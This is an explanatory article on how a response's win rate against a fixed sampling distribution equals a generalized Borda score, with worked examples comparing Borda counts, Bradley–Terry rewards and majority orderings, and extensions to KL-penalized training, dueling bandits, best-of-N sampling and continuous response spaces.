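# Win rate against a sampling distribution as a generalized Borda score

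## What are win rates, Borda counts, Bradley–Terry rewards and majority orderings?

The win rate of a response is the probability that a judge prefers it to another response to the same prompt. Researchers use win rates to compare and train language models. If the opposing response is drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the win rate is a generalized form of the Borda count, a voting method. Each response then has a single win rate, which can be used to rank the responses.

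The same preferences can also be used to order responses in other ways. The Bradley–Terry model, which is standard in training language models on human feedback, assigns each response a numerical reward and calculates preference probabilities from the differences between rewards. Pairwise majority voting places one response above another whenever more than half of the judges prefer it. These orderings can disagree even with only three responses.

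### From comparisons to probabilities

A prompt is the text that a language model receives, either a single request or the whole conversation so far. A response is the text that the model produces. The model samples each response from a probability distribution over possible responses, so the same prompt can lead to different text each time. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write π(y | x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. The definitions below are all for a fixed prompt, so they omit x.

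In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators typically see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what happens when annotators disagree, describes such data by a preference probability P(y ≻ y'), the probability that a randomly drawn judge prefers y to y'. A value of 0.55 may mean that 55 judges in 100 firmly prefer y and the other 45 y', or that all 100 waver and each picks y slightly more often than not. Any ordering that depends only on preference probabilities is the same in both cases.

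When a judge sees no difference between two responses, the tie counts as half a preference for each. If 40 judges in 100 prefer y, 20 prefer y' and 40 are indifferent, then P(y ≻ y') = 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. *CoArena* (2026), a paper on rating AI agents from head-to-head battles, follows this rule and describes it as the standard approximation. Its rating also treats a verdict of "both unacceptable" as a tie, since the judge has expressed no preference. Preference probabilities are purely relative, so P(y ≻ y') can be 0.5 whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible.

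One reason to split ties evenly is that many datasets record only which response a judge selected, with no option to declare a tie. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, point out that if indifferent judges are equally likely to choose either response, the share who select y equals the share who prefer y plus half the share who are indifferent. This assumption is more plausible when the two responses are shown in random order, because people may favour whichever they see first.

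Not every paper uses the half rule. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which studies how much human data it takes to tell two models apart, discards ties. In the case above, that would give 40/60, or about 0.67, instead of 0.60. Discarding ties never changes which of two responses has more support, but it moves each probability away from 1/2, and by more for pairs with many ties. It can therefore change an ordering based on averages of these probabilities.

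Under the half rule, P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) always sum to 1, and P(y ≻ y) = 1/2. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) defines the win rate of a policy π against a policy π' as the average of P(y ≻ y') over independent draws y from π and y' from π'. If π always returns the same response y, and π' is a fixed sampling distribution μ, this average is the generalized Borda score of y.

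### One hundred judges and three responses

Suppose that 100 judges read three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, and that each judge ranks them from best to worst.

| Judges | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A | B | C |
| 5 | A | C | B |
| 45 | B | C | A |

The groups of 50 and 5 judges rank A above both B and C, so P(A ≻ B) and P(A ≻ C) are both 0.55. The groups of 50 and 45 rank B above C, so P(B ≻ C) = 0.95. The complement rule gives the remaining probabilities. Each entry below is the probability that a judge prefers the row response to the column response.

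| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| **B** | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| **C** | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

This matrix holds less information than the ballots, since other sets of 100 ballots would produce the same nine numbers. For language models, the matrix is usually the most we can hope to recover, because nobody ranks every possible response to a prompt. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) contrasts the standard voting problem, in which every voter submits a ballot covering a fixed and finite list of alternatives, with preference data for language models, which consist of comparisons between two completions at a time. A method of ordering responses is therefore much more useful if it can work from pairwise probabilities alone, as all three methods here can.

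### The Borda count

In the classical Borda count, each voter ranks all m candidates. A first place earns m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and so on down to 0 for last place, and the candidate with the most points wins. With three candidates, the points are 2, 1 and 0.

A has 55 first places and 45 last places, for 110 points. B has 45 first places, 50 second places and 5 last places, for 90 + 50 = 140 points. C has 50 second places and 50 last places, for 50 points. The Borda ordering is B, A, C.

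The Borda count can be computed from head-to-head votes alone, without full rankings. A ballot gives each candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it, so a candidate's points across all ballots equal the total votes it receives in its head-to-head contests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* calculates the scores for a 21-voter election both ways and gets the same totals. In the example, B receives 45 votes against A and 95 against C, for a total of 140. A receives 55 against each of the others, which again gives 110, and C receives 45 and 5, for a total of 50. Each total is 100 times the sum of the off-diagonal entries in the response's row of the matrix.

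### Pairwise majority

The majority ordering places y above y' when P(y ≻ y') exceeds 1/2. The size of the majority does not matter, so a 51 to 49 win counts as much as a 95 to 5 win. In the example, A beats both B and C, and B beats C, so the majority ordering is A, B, C.

A is also the Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to every other response. The term is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary, who opposed him over how to count votes. The more common definition requires a Condorcet winner to win all its contests, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* also allows it to tie some of them. According to the same entry, both methods originated well before the eighteenth century. Ramon Llull proposed pairwise majority voting in the Middle Ages, and Nicolas Cusanus (1401–1464) proposed a variant of the Borda count.

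Condorcet gave an example where the majority ordering and the Borda count pick different winners. In his 1785 example, which has 81 voters, one candidate beats each of the other two head to head, the closer contest by 41 votes to 40, but has 101 Borda points against 109 for the runner-up. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with only five people choosing among three colours. Three rank blue, red, green and two rank red, green, blue. Blue wins both of its contests by three votes to two, but red has 7 Borda points and blue has 6.

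Majority voting, unlike the Borda count, may fail to produce an ordering. Take three judges and three other responses, X, Y and Z. One judge ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the last Z, X, Y. Two of the three judges prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. All three probabilities are 2/3, and the majority preferences form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. Each judge's ranking is consistent, and the cycle arises only when the rankings are combined. The Borda count gives each response 3 points, so they tie. When cycles are possible, majority preferences have to be compared with a numerical score pair by pair, because no score can reproduce a cycle.

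### The Bradley–Terry model

Borda points and majorities are summaries of whatever preferences the judges happen to have. The Bradley–Terry model is different in kind, because it is an assumption about what those preferences look like. Under the model each response has a reward r(y), a real number, and

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at t = 0, so responses with equal rewards split the judges evenly. A lead of 1 in reward gives a preference probability of about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves the preference probabilities unchanged.

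Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the Bradley–Terry model in 1952, but Bradley credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with proposing it first, in 1929, for chess competitions. Bradley's interest came from taste tests, where there is no natural measuring scale and people find it easier to compare a few samples at a time. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, fits the model to 372 comparisons among four variations of a single product. In 140 comparisons between the first two variations, tasters chose the first 28 times, and the fitted model gives 24.14. For all five pairs that the tasters compared, the fitted and observed counts differ by less than four, and a statistical test gives no reason to doubt the model. Bradley reports that the model usually fits consumer data well. When it doesn't, the cause is often that judges react to a characteristic that only some of the items have.

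A link function turns a difference in rewards into a preference probability. It must be increasing and satisfy F(t) = 1 − F(−t), so that the probabilities of the two sides of a comparison sum to 1. The logistic function is one choice. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 model leads to the cumulative normal distribution instead, and Bradley notes that the two give very similar results in practice. If a model of this kind holds, y beats y' in a majority vote exactly when y has the higher reward, so majority cycles cannot occur. The plain model has no separate outcome for a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two older extensions, by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson, that add a parameter to give ties their own probability. Counting each tie as half a win avoids the extra parameter.

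Bradley–Terry rewards are useful for language models because they can extend to responses that no judge has seen. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reward in RLHF is a function of the prompt and the response together, and that once a developer has trained it on comparisons, it can predict preferences for new pairs. But the model strongly restricts the pairwise probabilities. With n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 of them, which could in principle all vary separately, while the model has only n − 1 free numbers. For 100 responses, that is 4,950 probabilities and 99 free numbers.

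The restriction is easiest to see in log-odds, which are log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) presents the Bradley–Terry model as the special case in which the log-odds of preferring y to y' equal r(y) − r(y'). Under this model, the log-odds for A over C must equal the log-odds for A over B plus the log-odds for B over C. For the 100 judges, those are 0.20 and 2.94, which sum to about 3.14, a probability of 0.96. The judges' actual figure for A over C is 0.55, so no rewards for A, B and C can generate these preferences, even though every judge has a consistent ranking and the majority ordering contains no cycle.

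A developer can still fit a Bradley–Terry reward to these judges' preferences. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which selects the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. It returns a number for each of A, B and C even if the data don't obey the model. A fitted reward, which is the output of maximum likelihood, is therefore easy to confuse with a true reward, which generates the preferences and exists only if the model holds. These judges' preferences don't obey the model, so there is no true reward for them, only a fitted one.

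When does ranking responses by their win rate against a fixed distribution give the same order as a Bradley–Terry reward, true or fitted? And when does it give the same order as the majority? For these 100 judges, the classical Borda count ranks B first, but the majority ranks A first.

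## Why does the chance of beating a random draw equal a Borda score?

The generalized Borda score of a response y is its average preference probability against opponents from a sampling distribution μ:

B_μ(y) = E[P(y ≻ y')], where y' is a random draw from μ.

If the set of responses is finite, the score is the sum of μ(y') P(y ≻ y') over all responses y'. If the set is continuous, an integral replaces the sum.

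The generalized Borda score B_μ(y) is the chance that y beats a random draw from μ. Suppose we draw an opponent from μ and pick a judge at random to compare it with y. If the opponent is y', y wins with probability P(y ≻ y'). The overall chance of a win is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each opponent is drawn, which is B_μ(y). On a single ballot, a response's ordinary Borda count likewise determines its chance of beating an opponent picked uniformly at random. The generalized score averages over many judges and allows some opponents to be drawn more often than others.

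### The win rate of a policy

For a finite set of responses, the win rate of a policy π against μ is

Σ_y Σ_y' π(y) μ(y') P(y ≻ y').

The factor π(y) does not depend on y', so it can move outside the inner sum:

Σ_y π(y) [Σ_y' μ(y') P(y ≻ y')] = Σ_y π(y) B_μ(y).

The sum in brackets is the score of y. A policy's win rate is therefore the average score of its own responses.

This identity assumes no model of the preferences. The derivation only regroups a sum, so it also works when majority preferences form a cycle. Under a uniform μ, X, Y and Z from the earlier cycle each have a score of (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2, so every policy has a win rate of 1/2. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) makes the related point that preference comparison data can determine a policy's win rate against a reference policy without the Bradley–Terry model.

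The identity also shows how to improve a policy. Moving probability ε from response y' to response y changes the win rate by ε(B_μ(y) − B_μ(y')), which is a gain whenever y has the higher score. Without other constraints, a policy maximizes its win rate by putting all its probability on a response with the highest score. Hosseini and colleagues use this in their proofs, where they find the strongest reply to a fixed policy by considering only policies that always return the same response.

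Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that the only evaluations that meet two conditions are averages of h(P(y ≻ y')) for some increasing function h. The win rate is the case h(p) = p. The first condition is that the evaluation must increase with the preference probability when the prompt, the response and the opponent are all fixed. The second is that it must be linear, so that a half-and-half mixture of two policies gets the average of their two evaluations, and likewise for mixtures of prompts or opponents. The average form comes mainly from linearity, which rules out judging a policy by its worst response, for example, so the theorem is persuasive only if we already wanted an average.

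The comparison distribution μ can be chosen freely. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the model that generates the candidate responses, so the win rate measures improvement over that model, but notes that any comparison distribution could be used instead. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* suggests the distribution behind the second response in each recorded comparison, because the data then already contain responses drawn from μ.

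### Recovering the ballot count

Suppose that n judges rank m responses and that μ is uniform, so each response has probability 1/m. Since a response's Borda points equal its total head-to-head votes, dividing them by n gives the sum of P(y ≻ y') over the other m − 1 responses. A draw from μ can also return y itself, which adds P(y ≻ y) = 1/2. Hence

B_μ(y) = (Borda points / n + 1/2) / m.

For the 100 judges who ranked A, B and C, A's score is (1.10 + 0.50)/3 = 0.533. The same formula gives 0.633 for B and 0.333 for C. The score increases with Borda points, so the order is still B, A, C.

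Some papers leave out the comparison of a response with itself. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) averages over only the other m − 1 options. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) keeps the extra 1/2 from that comparison and notes that this only multiplies every difference between scores by (m − 1)/m.

| | Borda points | Score | Score without self-comparison |
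|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 110 | 0.533 | 0.550 |
| **B** | 140 | 0.633 | 0.700 |
| **C** | 50 | 0.333 | 0.250 |

This equivalence depends on μ being uniform. Suppose μ returns B with probability 0.8 and A and C with probability 0.1 each. A then scores 0.545 and B scores 0.540. If we exclude each response from its own pool of opponents and rescale the remaining weights, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.70, so B ranks above A. When self-comparisons are included, B's opponent is usually B itself, which keeps its score close to 1/2. The identity for policies holds only with self-comparisons included, because two independent draws can return the same response.

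With real language models, we usually have to estimate the score from samples. Hosseini and colleagues test a method that draws N responses from a reference policy, compares every pair using a preference model, and returns the response with the highest average against the other N − 1. The average excludes only the response's own draw, so another draw with identical text still counts as an opponent and contributes 1/2. Each response's average is therefore an unbiased estimate of its score against the reference policy under the preference model.

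### The average score is always 1/2

Averaged over μ itself, the score is always 1/2, whatever the preferences. Write S for this average:

S = Σ_y μ(y) B_μ(y) = Σ_y Σ_y' μ(y) μ(y') P(y ≻ y').

Swapping the names y and y' does not change the sum, so S is also the sum of μ(y) μ(y') P(y' ≻ y). Adding the two versions gives

2S = Σ_y Σ_y' μ(y) μ(y') [P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y)].

The bracket is always 1 and the weights sum to 1, so 2S = 1 and S = 1/2. A draw from μ therefore beats another draw from μ half the time. The uniform scores of A, B and C sum to 1.5, which matches an average of 1/2.

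A score above 1/2 therefore means that a response does better than a typical draw from μ, but the response may still be bad. Scores against different distributions are not comparable. For example, B scores 0.633 against a uniform draw, 0.95 against a policy that always returns C, and 0.45 against one that always returns A.

Both μ and the preference probabilities depend on the prompt x, so each prompt has its own set of scores, with a μ-average of 1/2. If one response scores 0.7 on an easy prompt and another scores 0.7 on a hard one, we can't tell from the scores which is better in absolute terms. To get a policy's overall win rate, we average the scores of its responses to each prompt, then average the results over prompts. A policy with a win rate of 0.9 on half of the prompts and 0.3 on the other half has an overall win rate of 0.6.

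### Optimizing the score with a penalty

Developers rarely want a policy that returns one response every time. They usually start from a reference policy π_ref, such as a model that already writes fluently, and add a cost for moving away from it. The usual cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

which is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, propose maximizing the win rate against a fixed μ minus this penalty:

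Σ_y π(y) B_μ(y) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The positive number τ sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution μ supplies the opponents and π_ref is the policy to stay close to, but a developer can use the same model for both.

The solution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(B_μ(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives B_μ(y) = τ log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

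τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero, and it equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique maximizer. With many prompts, the same formula applies to each prompt, provided the policy's probabilities on each one can be set independently.

Dividing the solution by π_ref(y) gives π*(y)/π_ref(y) = exp(B_μ(y)/τ)/Z, so a response with a higher score has a higher ratio of new to reference probability. Its new probability is not necessarily higher, because a response that was common under π_ref may stay common even if its score is mediocre. Suppose π_ref returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, μ is uniform, and τ = 0.1.

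| | Score | Reference probability | New probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.533 | 0.70 | 0.557 | 0.80 |
| **B** | 0.633 | 0.20 | 0.432 | 2.16 |
| **C** | 0.333 | 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.11 |

B has the highest score and its probability more than doubles, but A is still the most likely response. The win rate rises from 0.533 to 0.574. B becomes more likely than A only when τ falls below about 0.08, and its probability approaches 1 as τ approaches zero. If π_ref gives every response the same probability, the new probabilities rank the responses in the same order as the scores. Halpern and colleagues state the same rule about ratios for a policy trained on a fitted reward.

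Because every score lies between 0 and 1, the penalty always has some effect. Azar and colleagues illustrate this with two responses, where every judge prefers the first. With a uniform μ, their scores are 3/4 and 1/4. If π_ref is also uniform, the new policy returns the first response with probability σ(0.5/τ), or about 0.62 for τ = 1. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two rewards would have to be infinite to match a preference probability of 1, and the policy would then always return the first response, however large τ was.

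A developer can approach this solution without calculating any scores. For any two responses, the solution satisfies

log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π*(y')/π_ref(y')) = (B_μ(y) − B_μ(y'))/τ.

Each record in a preference dataset shows which of two responses was preferred, not the difference in scores on the right. Azar and colleagues prove that if both responses are independent draws from μ, replacing the difference in scores with this preference changes a squared-error loss only by a constant. Their proof uses the fact that the μ-average of the score is 1/2. They call the method identity preference optimization (IPO). It needs μ and π_ref to cover the same responses. If π_ref can produce a response that μ never does, the loss doesn't determine that response's probability, even though its score against μ is well defined.

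### Where the definition comes from

The score appeared in machine learning well before anyone applied it to language models. In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options (arms) and sees only which one wins a noisy comparison. Urvoy and colleagues (2013), in *Generic Exploration and K-Armed Voting Bandits*, generalized the problem to comparisons that reflect the mixed preferences of a crowd. Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, credits them with the normalized Borda count, the probability that an arm beats another arm picked uniformly at random. An arm with the highest score is called a Borda winner, and there is always at least one, whereas a Condorcet winner may not exist.

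This probability is easy to sample. Jamieson and colleagues describe a "Borda reduction", in which the learner compares an arm with a random opponent and records 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The average converges to the arm's score, so the learner can use any algorithm designed for ordinary numerical rewards. They also show that, without further assumptions about the preferences, the number of comparisons needed to find the Borda winner grows with the inverse square of the gaps between its score and the others, so halving a gap roughly quadruples the comparisons needed to detect it. For A and B, whose uniform scores differ by 0.1, about 190 comparisons each make the gap twice its standard error.

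Random opponents can also add to a learner's loss. Wu and colleagues consider a learner whose loss in each comparison includes the shortfall of both arms, as it might for a recommendation service that shows a user two items. Uniformly random opponents have an average score of 1/2, so they add the same average loss in every round, even after the learner has found the best arm. Methods for this setting therefore have to limit their random comparisons.

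Azar and colleagues defined the same average for language models and called it "expected preference". Their μ is the behaviour policy, which generated the responses in the dataset. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows what happens when μ is not fixed. If the opponents come from the current policy, the scores change whenever the policy does, and training can settle only at a policy that satisfies π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(B_π(y)/τ), with π on both sides. This policy is the equilibrium of a game between two policies, each optimised to beat the other while staying close to π_ref. With a fixed μ, the scores are also fixed, so the formula gives the solution directly.

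*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) introduces the name "weighted Borda score" in a study of preferences that change over time. Its formula is the one above, with arms as the responses and arbitrary weights as μ. Uniform weights recover the ordinary Borda score. If a Condorcet winner exists, putting all the weight on it makes it a top scorer, and every other arm scores lower by the amount its chance of beating the winner falls below 0.5. In the example, putting all the weight on A gives A a score of 0.50 and B and C 0.45 each. These scores identify A as the majority's favourite but don't show that the majority prefers B to C. Choosing these weights also requires the learner to know the Condorcet winner in advance, which Suk and Agarwal describe as the main difficulty of the approach.

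In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues apply the Borda name to language-model responses. Their sampling distribution is the one that generates the candidates for comparison, and they count a response compared with itself as a tie. They write the score as an expectation, which also works for infinitely many responses. Azar and colleagues, like the bandit papers, assume a finite set.

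## What changes when the space of responses is continuous?

Texts can at least be listed one by one, so a sum is enough to define their scores, even if it has infinitely many terms. Images, sounds and the movements of a robot arm can vary continuously, and any single one usually has probability zero. The sum then becomes an integral:

B_μ(y) = ∫ P(y ≻ y') dμ(y').

The definition requires μ to be a probability measure, which assigns probabilities to sets of responses instead of to each response separately. P must also be measurable so that the average is well defined. Any preference function likely to come up in practice meets this condition. Since P lies between 0 and 1, the integral is always finite.

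The earlier results carry over. The win rate of a policy π is still the integral of B_μ over π, because the order of integration does not matter for a bounded function (Fubini's theorem). Swapping y and y' still shows that the μ-average of the score is 1/2. If μ gives every individual response probability zero, it no longer matters whether self-comparisons count, because they occur with probability zero.

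### Choosing the opponents

In a finite list, we can score y by counting the responses it beats. This doesn't work in a continuous space, where y typically beats infinitely many responses and loses to infinitely many others. We instead need the share of responses that y beats, which depends on how we weight the responses.

Uniform weights depend on the coordinates used to describe the responses. Suppose that responses differ only in length, from 10 to 1,000 words, and treat length as continuous. Of 100 judges, 60 always prefer the longer response and 40 prefer whichever is closer to 100 words. The share of opponents shorter than 100 words is 9% if μ is uniform over length, but half if μ is uniform over the logarithm of length.

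| | Score, uniform over length | Score, uniform over log length |
|---|---|---|
| **100 words** | 0.455 | 0.700 |
| **1,000 words** | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The judges are the same in both columns, but the order of the two responses reverses. Some spaces, such as the real line and the set of all finite texts, have no uniform distribution. Anyone who reports a score on a continuous space therefore has to say which μ it uses.

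The distribution can also mix a continuous part with point masses, which are single responses with positive probability. If a system returns the same blank image 30% of the time, 30% of that image's comparisons are with itself, and these ties add 0.15 to its score.

A response that μ never produces still has a score, because only its opponents have to be drawn from μ. In the example, a 2,000-word response lies outside the range of μ. The 60 judges who like longer responses prefer it to every opponent and the other 40 prefer it to none, so it scores 0.60.

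### When is there a best response?

A finite list always contains a response with the highest score. A continuous space might not, but there are simple conditions that guarantee one.

Suppose that P(y ≻ y') is continuous in y for every opponent y'. If the responses y₁, y₂, … approach y, then P(yₙ ≻ y') approaches P(y ≻ y'). These probabilities are all between 0 and 1, so their averages over μ also converge, by the dominated convergence theorem. B_μ(yₙ) therefore approaches B_μ(y), so the score is continuous. If the space of responses is also compact (in Euclidean space, closed and bounded), some response has the highest score, because a continuous function on a compact space reaches its maximum.

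Without compactness, there may be no response with the highest score. For example, if the responses are all the real numbers and the Bradley–Terry reward is r(y) = y, the score is the average of σ(y − y') over y' drawn from μ, which increases with y and approaches 1 without reaching it. If μ is a standard normal distribution, the score is 0.5 at y = 0, about 0.989 at y = 5 and about 0.9999 at y = 10. Since any response can be improved on by a larger one, no policy has the highest win rate either.

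Adding the KL penalty solves this problem. The optimal policy is still π_ref(y) exp(B_μ(y)/τ)/Z, with densities in place of probabilities and an integral for Z. Because the score is between 0 and 1, Z is between 1 and e^(1/τ), so the formula always gives a proper distribution. If the raw reward replaces the score, Z can be infinite. This happens when the reward is r(y) = y, π_ref has density e^(−y) on the positive numbers, and τ = 0.5, because Z is then the integral of e^(2y)e^(−y) = e^y.

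### With one consistent judge, the score is a percentile

Consider a single judge who always prefers the response with the higher reward. P(y ≻ y') is then 1, 0 or, for equal rewards, 1/2, and

B_μ(y) = μ(r(y') < r(y)) + ½ μ(r(y') = r(y)).

This is the percentile of y among draws from μ, written as a fraction, with ties counted half. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) calls it the "calibrated reward". It doesn't change if every reward is multiplied by 10 or transformed by any other increasing function. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* gives this as one reason to study win rates instead of expected rewards. If judges only compare responses, it is unclear whether the sizes of the rewards mean anything beyond how they rank the responses.

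If ties have probability zero, the scores of draws from μ are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For example, a tenth of draws score above 0.9 because they are in the top tenth. Scores are closer to 1/2 when the judge is noisy, and a judge who chooses at random gives every response a score of 1/2.

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from μ and returns the one with the highest reward. Since the scores of responses drawn from μ are uniformly distributed, its expected score is the expected maximum of N independent uniform numbers, N/(N + 1). We can also derive this by counting the opponent as another draw from μ. Each of the N + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(N + 1). The win rate is 0.8 for N = 4 and 0.9 for N = 9, whatever μ is.

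With ties, N/(N + 1) is only an upper bound on the win rate. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that if different responses have different rewards and no response has probability above δ, the win rate is at most (N − 1)δ/2 below this bound. For N = 16 and δ = 0.001, the gap is at most 0.0075. But if μ returns the best response 30% of the time, even an unlimited N gives a win rate of only 0.85, because 30% of the comparisons are ties, which count as half a win.

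The formula also assumes that the response is selected using the judge's own reward. If that reward is replaced by a learned approximation, best-of-N with a large N can select responses that score highly because of the approximation's errors. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* finds that best-of-N remains vulnerable to this problem when performance is measured by win rate.

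The uniform distribution also makes the penalized problem easier. Z is hard to calculate for most rewards, which is why many training methods compare responses in pairs, so that Z cancels out. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, instead replace the reward with its percentile under π_ref. This is the score with μ = π_ref, and without ties its average of exp(B_μ(y)/τ) is

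Z = ∫₀¹ e^(u/τ) du = τ(e^(1/τ) − 1).

For τ = 0.1, Z is about 2,200. The optimal policy raises the probability of responses above the 77th percentile and lowers the probability of the rest. Its win rate against π_ref is 0.90, the same as for the best of nine draws from π_ref. These figures are the same for every prompt and model, so a developer can train on one response at a time. By contrast, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if raw rewards followed a standard normal distribution, estimating Z from samples at τ = 0.1 would take roughly 10⁴⁰ draws.

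### With many judges, it is an average of percentiles

When many judges each have a consistent ranking, the score is the average of the percentiles they give the response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for a finite set with uniform weights. Their proof swaps the order of averaging over opponents and judges, which works for any μ. The judges can also be one person in different moods, or the same annotators following different instructions.

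Because the score averages percentiles rather than the rewards themselves, it gives less weight to extreme likes and dislikes. Suppose that a judge's rewards for draws from μ are normally distributed. Improving a response from the mean to one standard deviation above it raises its percentile from 50 to 84, but an equal improvement from two to three standard deviations above the mean raises it only from 97.7 to 99.9. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students. The few students who need the grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it, but comparisons don't record how much. The researchers also note, however, that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

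They also test their methods on a continuous example whose scores can be worked out by hand. The responses are the numbers from 0 to 1, and μ is uniform. Two types of judge are equally common. Both value a response y below 0.8 at y, but from 0.8 upward, the first type values it at 2y and the second at 0. The average value of every response is therefore y, which is highest at y = 1.

The first type ranks responses in order of y, so its percentile for y is simply y. The second type puts the top fifth of the range at the bottom, tied. Its percentile is y + 0.2 for responses between 0 and 0.8, and 0.1 from 0.8 upward. Averaging the two types gives

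B_μ(y) = y + 0.1 for 0 < y < 0.8, and B_μ(y) = y/2 + 0.05 for y ≥ 0.8.

The score climbs towards 0.9 as y approaches 0.8, drops to 0.45 at 0.8, and rises only to 0.55 at y = 1. No response scores 0.9, so there is no best response, even though the space is compact. Continuity fails because the judges' valuations jump at 0.8.

### Estimating the score from comparisons

The Borda reduction also works on a continuous space, so we can estimate the score without calculating an integral. The estimate is the share of wins in m comparisons, each with a newly drawn opponent and judge.

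Hoeffding's inequality says that the estimate is off by ε or more with probability at most 2exp(−2mε²). For an error below 0.02 with 95% confidence, we need

m ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 4,600 comparisons.

This figure is cautious, and the usual normal approximation gives at most about 2,400. Neither figure depends on the dimension of the space, so scoring an image takes no more comparisons than scoring a number.

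However, 4,600 comparisons give the score of only one response. To guarantee the same accuracy for 100 responses at once, the simplest argument requires about 10,400 comparisons for each. If the judge is consistent and we can calculate its rewards, we need far fewer opponents, because the same pool gives every response its percentile. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, 4,600 opponents are then enough for all responses together. With human judges and infinitely many responses, we have to assume that similar responses have similar scores.

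### The contextual Borda function

Xu, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *Zeroth Order Non-convex optimization with Dueling-Choice Bandits*, make an assumption of this kind to search a continuous space for the best point, using comparisons that are cheaper than direct measurements. They call the score under a uniform μ the "Borda function". Mehta, Neopane and colleagues (2023), in *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits*, extend it to problems with a context x, such as a prompt. Their contextual Borda function is

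B(x, y) = E[P(y ≻ y' | x)], where y' is uniform over the possible responses.

To estimate it, they use kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth function to data. A kernel measures how similar two prompt–response pairs are. Writing wᵢ = 1 if response yᵢ won its comparison on prompt xᵢ and 0 if it lost, the method chooses the function f that minimizes

Σᵢ (f(xᵢ, yᵢ) − wᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²,

where ‖f‖ is larger for rougher functions and λ > 0 sets the penalty on roughness. The opponents don't appear in this formula. Because they are random, the expected value of wᵢ is exactly the score of yᵢ on xᵢ, so the regression can treat each result as the score plus noise. The cost is that it discards the information about who the opponent was.

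The regression also gives upper and lower confidence bounds for each score, which Mehta and colleagues use to decide which comparison to request next. Their algorithm picks the prompt with the largest gap between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound. For that prompt, it picks the response with the highest upper bound and compares it with an opponent drawn uniformly at random.

The aim is a high reward, so an error in the score has to translate into a limited error in the reward. Mehta and colleagues assume that there is a constant L such that, on every prompt,

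(best reward − r(x, y)) / L ≤ best score − B(x, y).

A response whose score is within 0.01 of the best then has a reward within 0.01L of the best. If preferences follow a link function, the same responses maximize the score and the reward, and the assumption holds whenever the slope of the link is at least 1/L. But the slope of the logistic function approaches zero as the difference in reward grows, so no L works for unbounded rewards. Xu and colleagues state the missing condition, that rewards must be bounded. Even then, this argument needs an L of about 150 when rewards span a range of 5, and about 22,000 when they span a range of 10. The guarantee on the final policy's reward is proportional to L, so it is weak when rewards vary widely.

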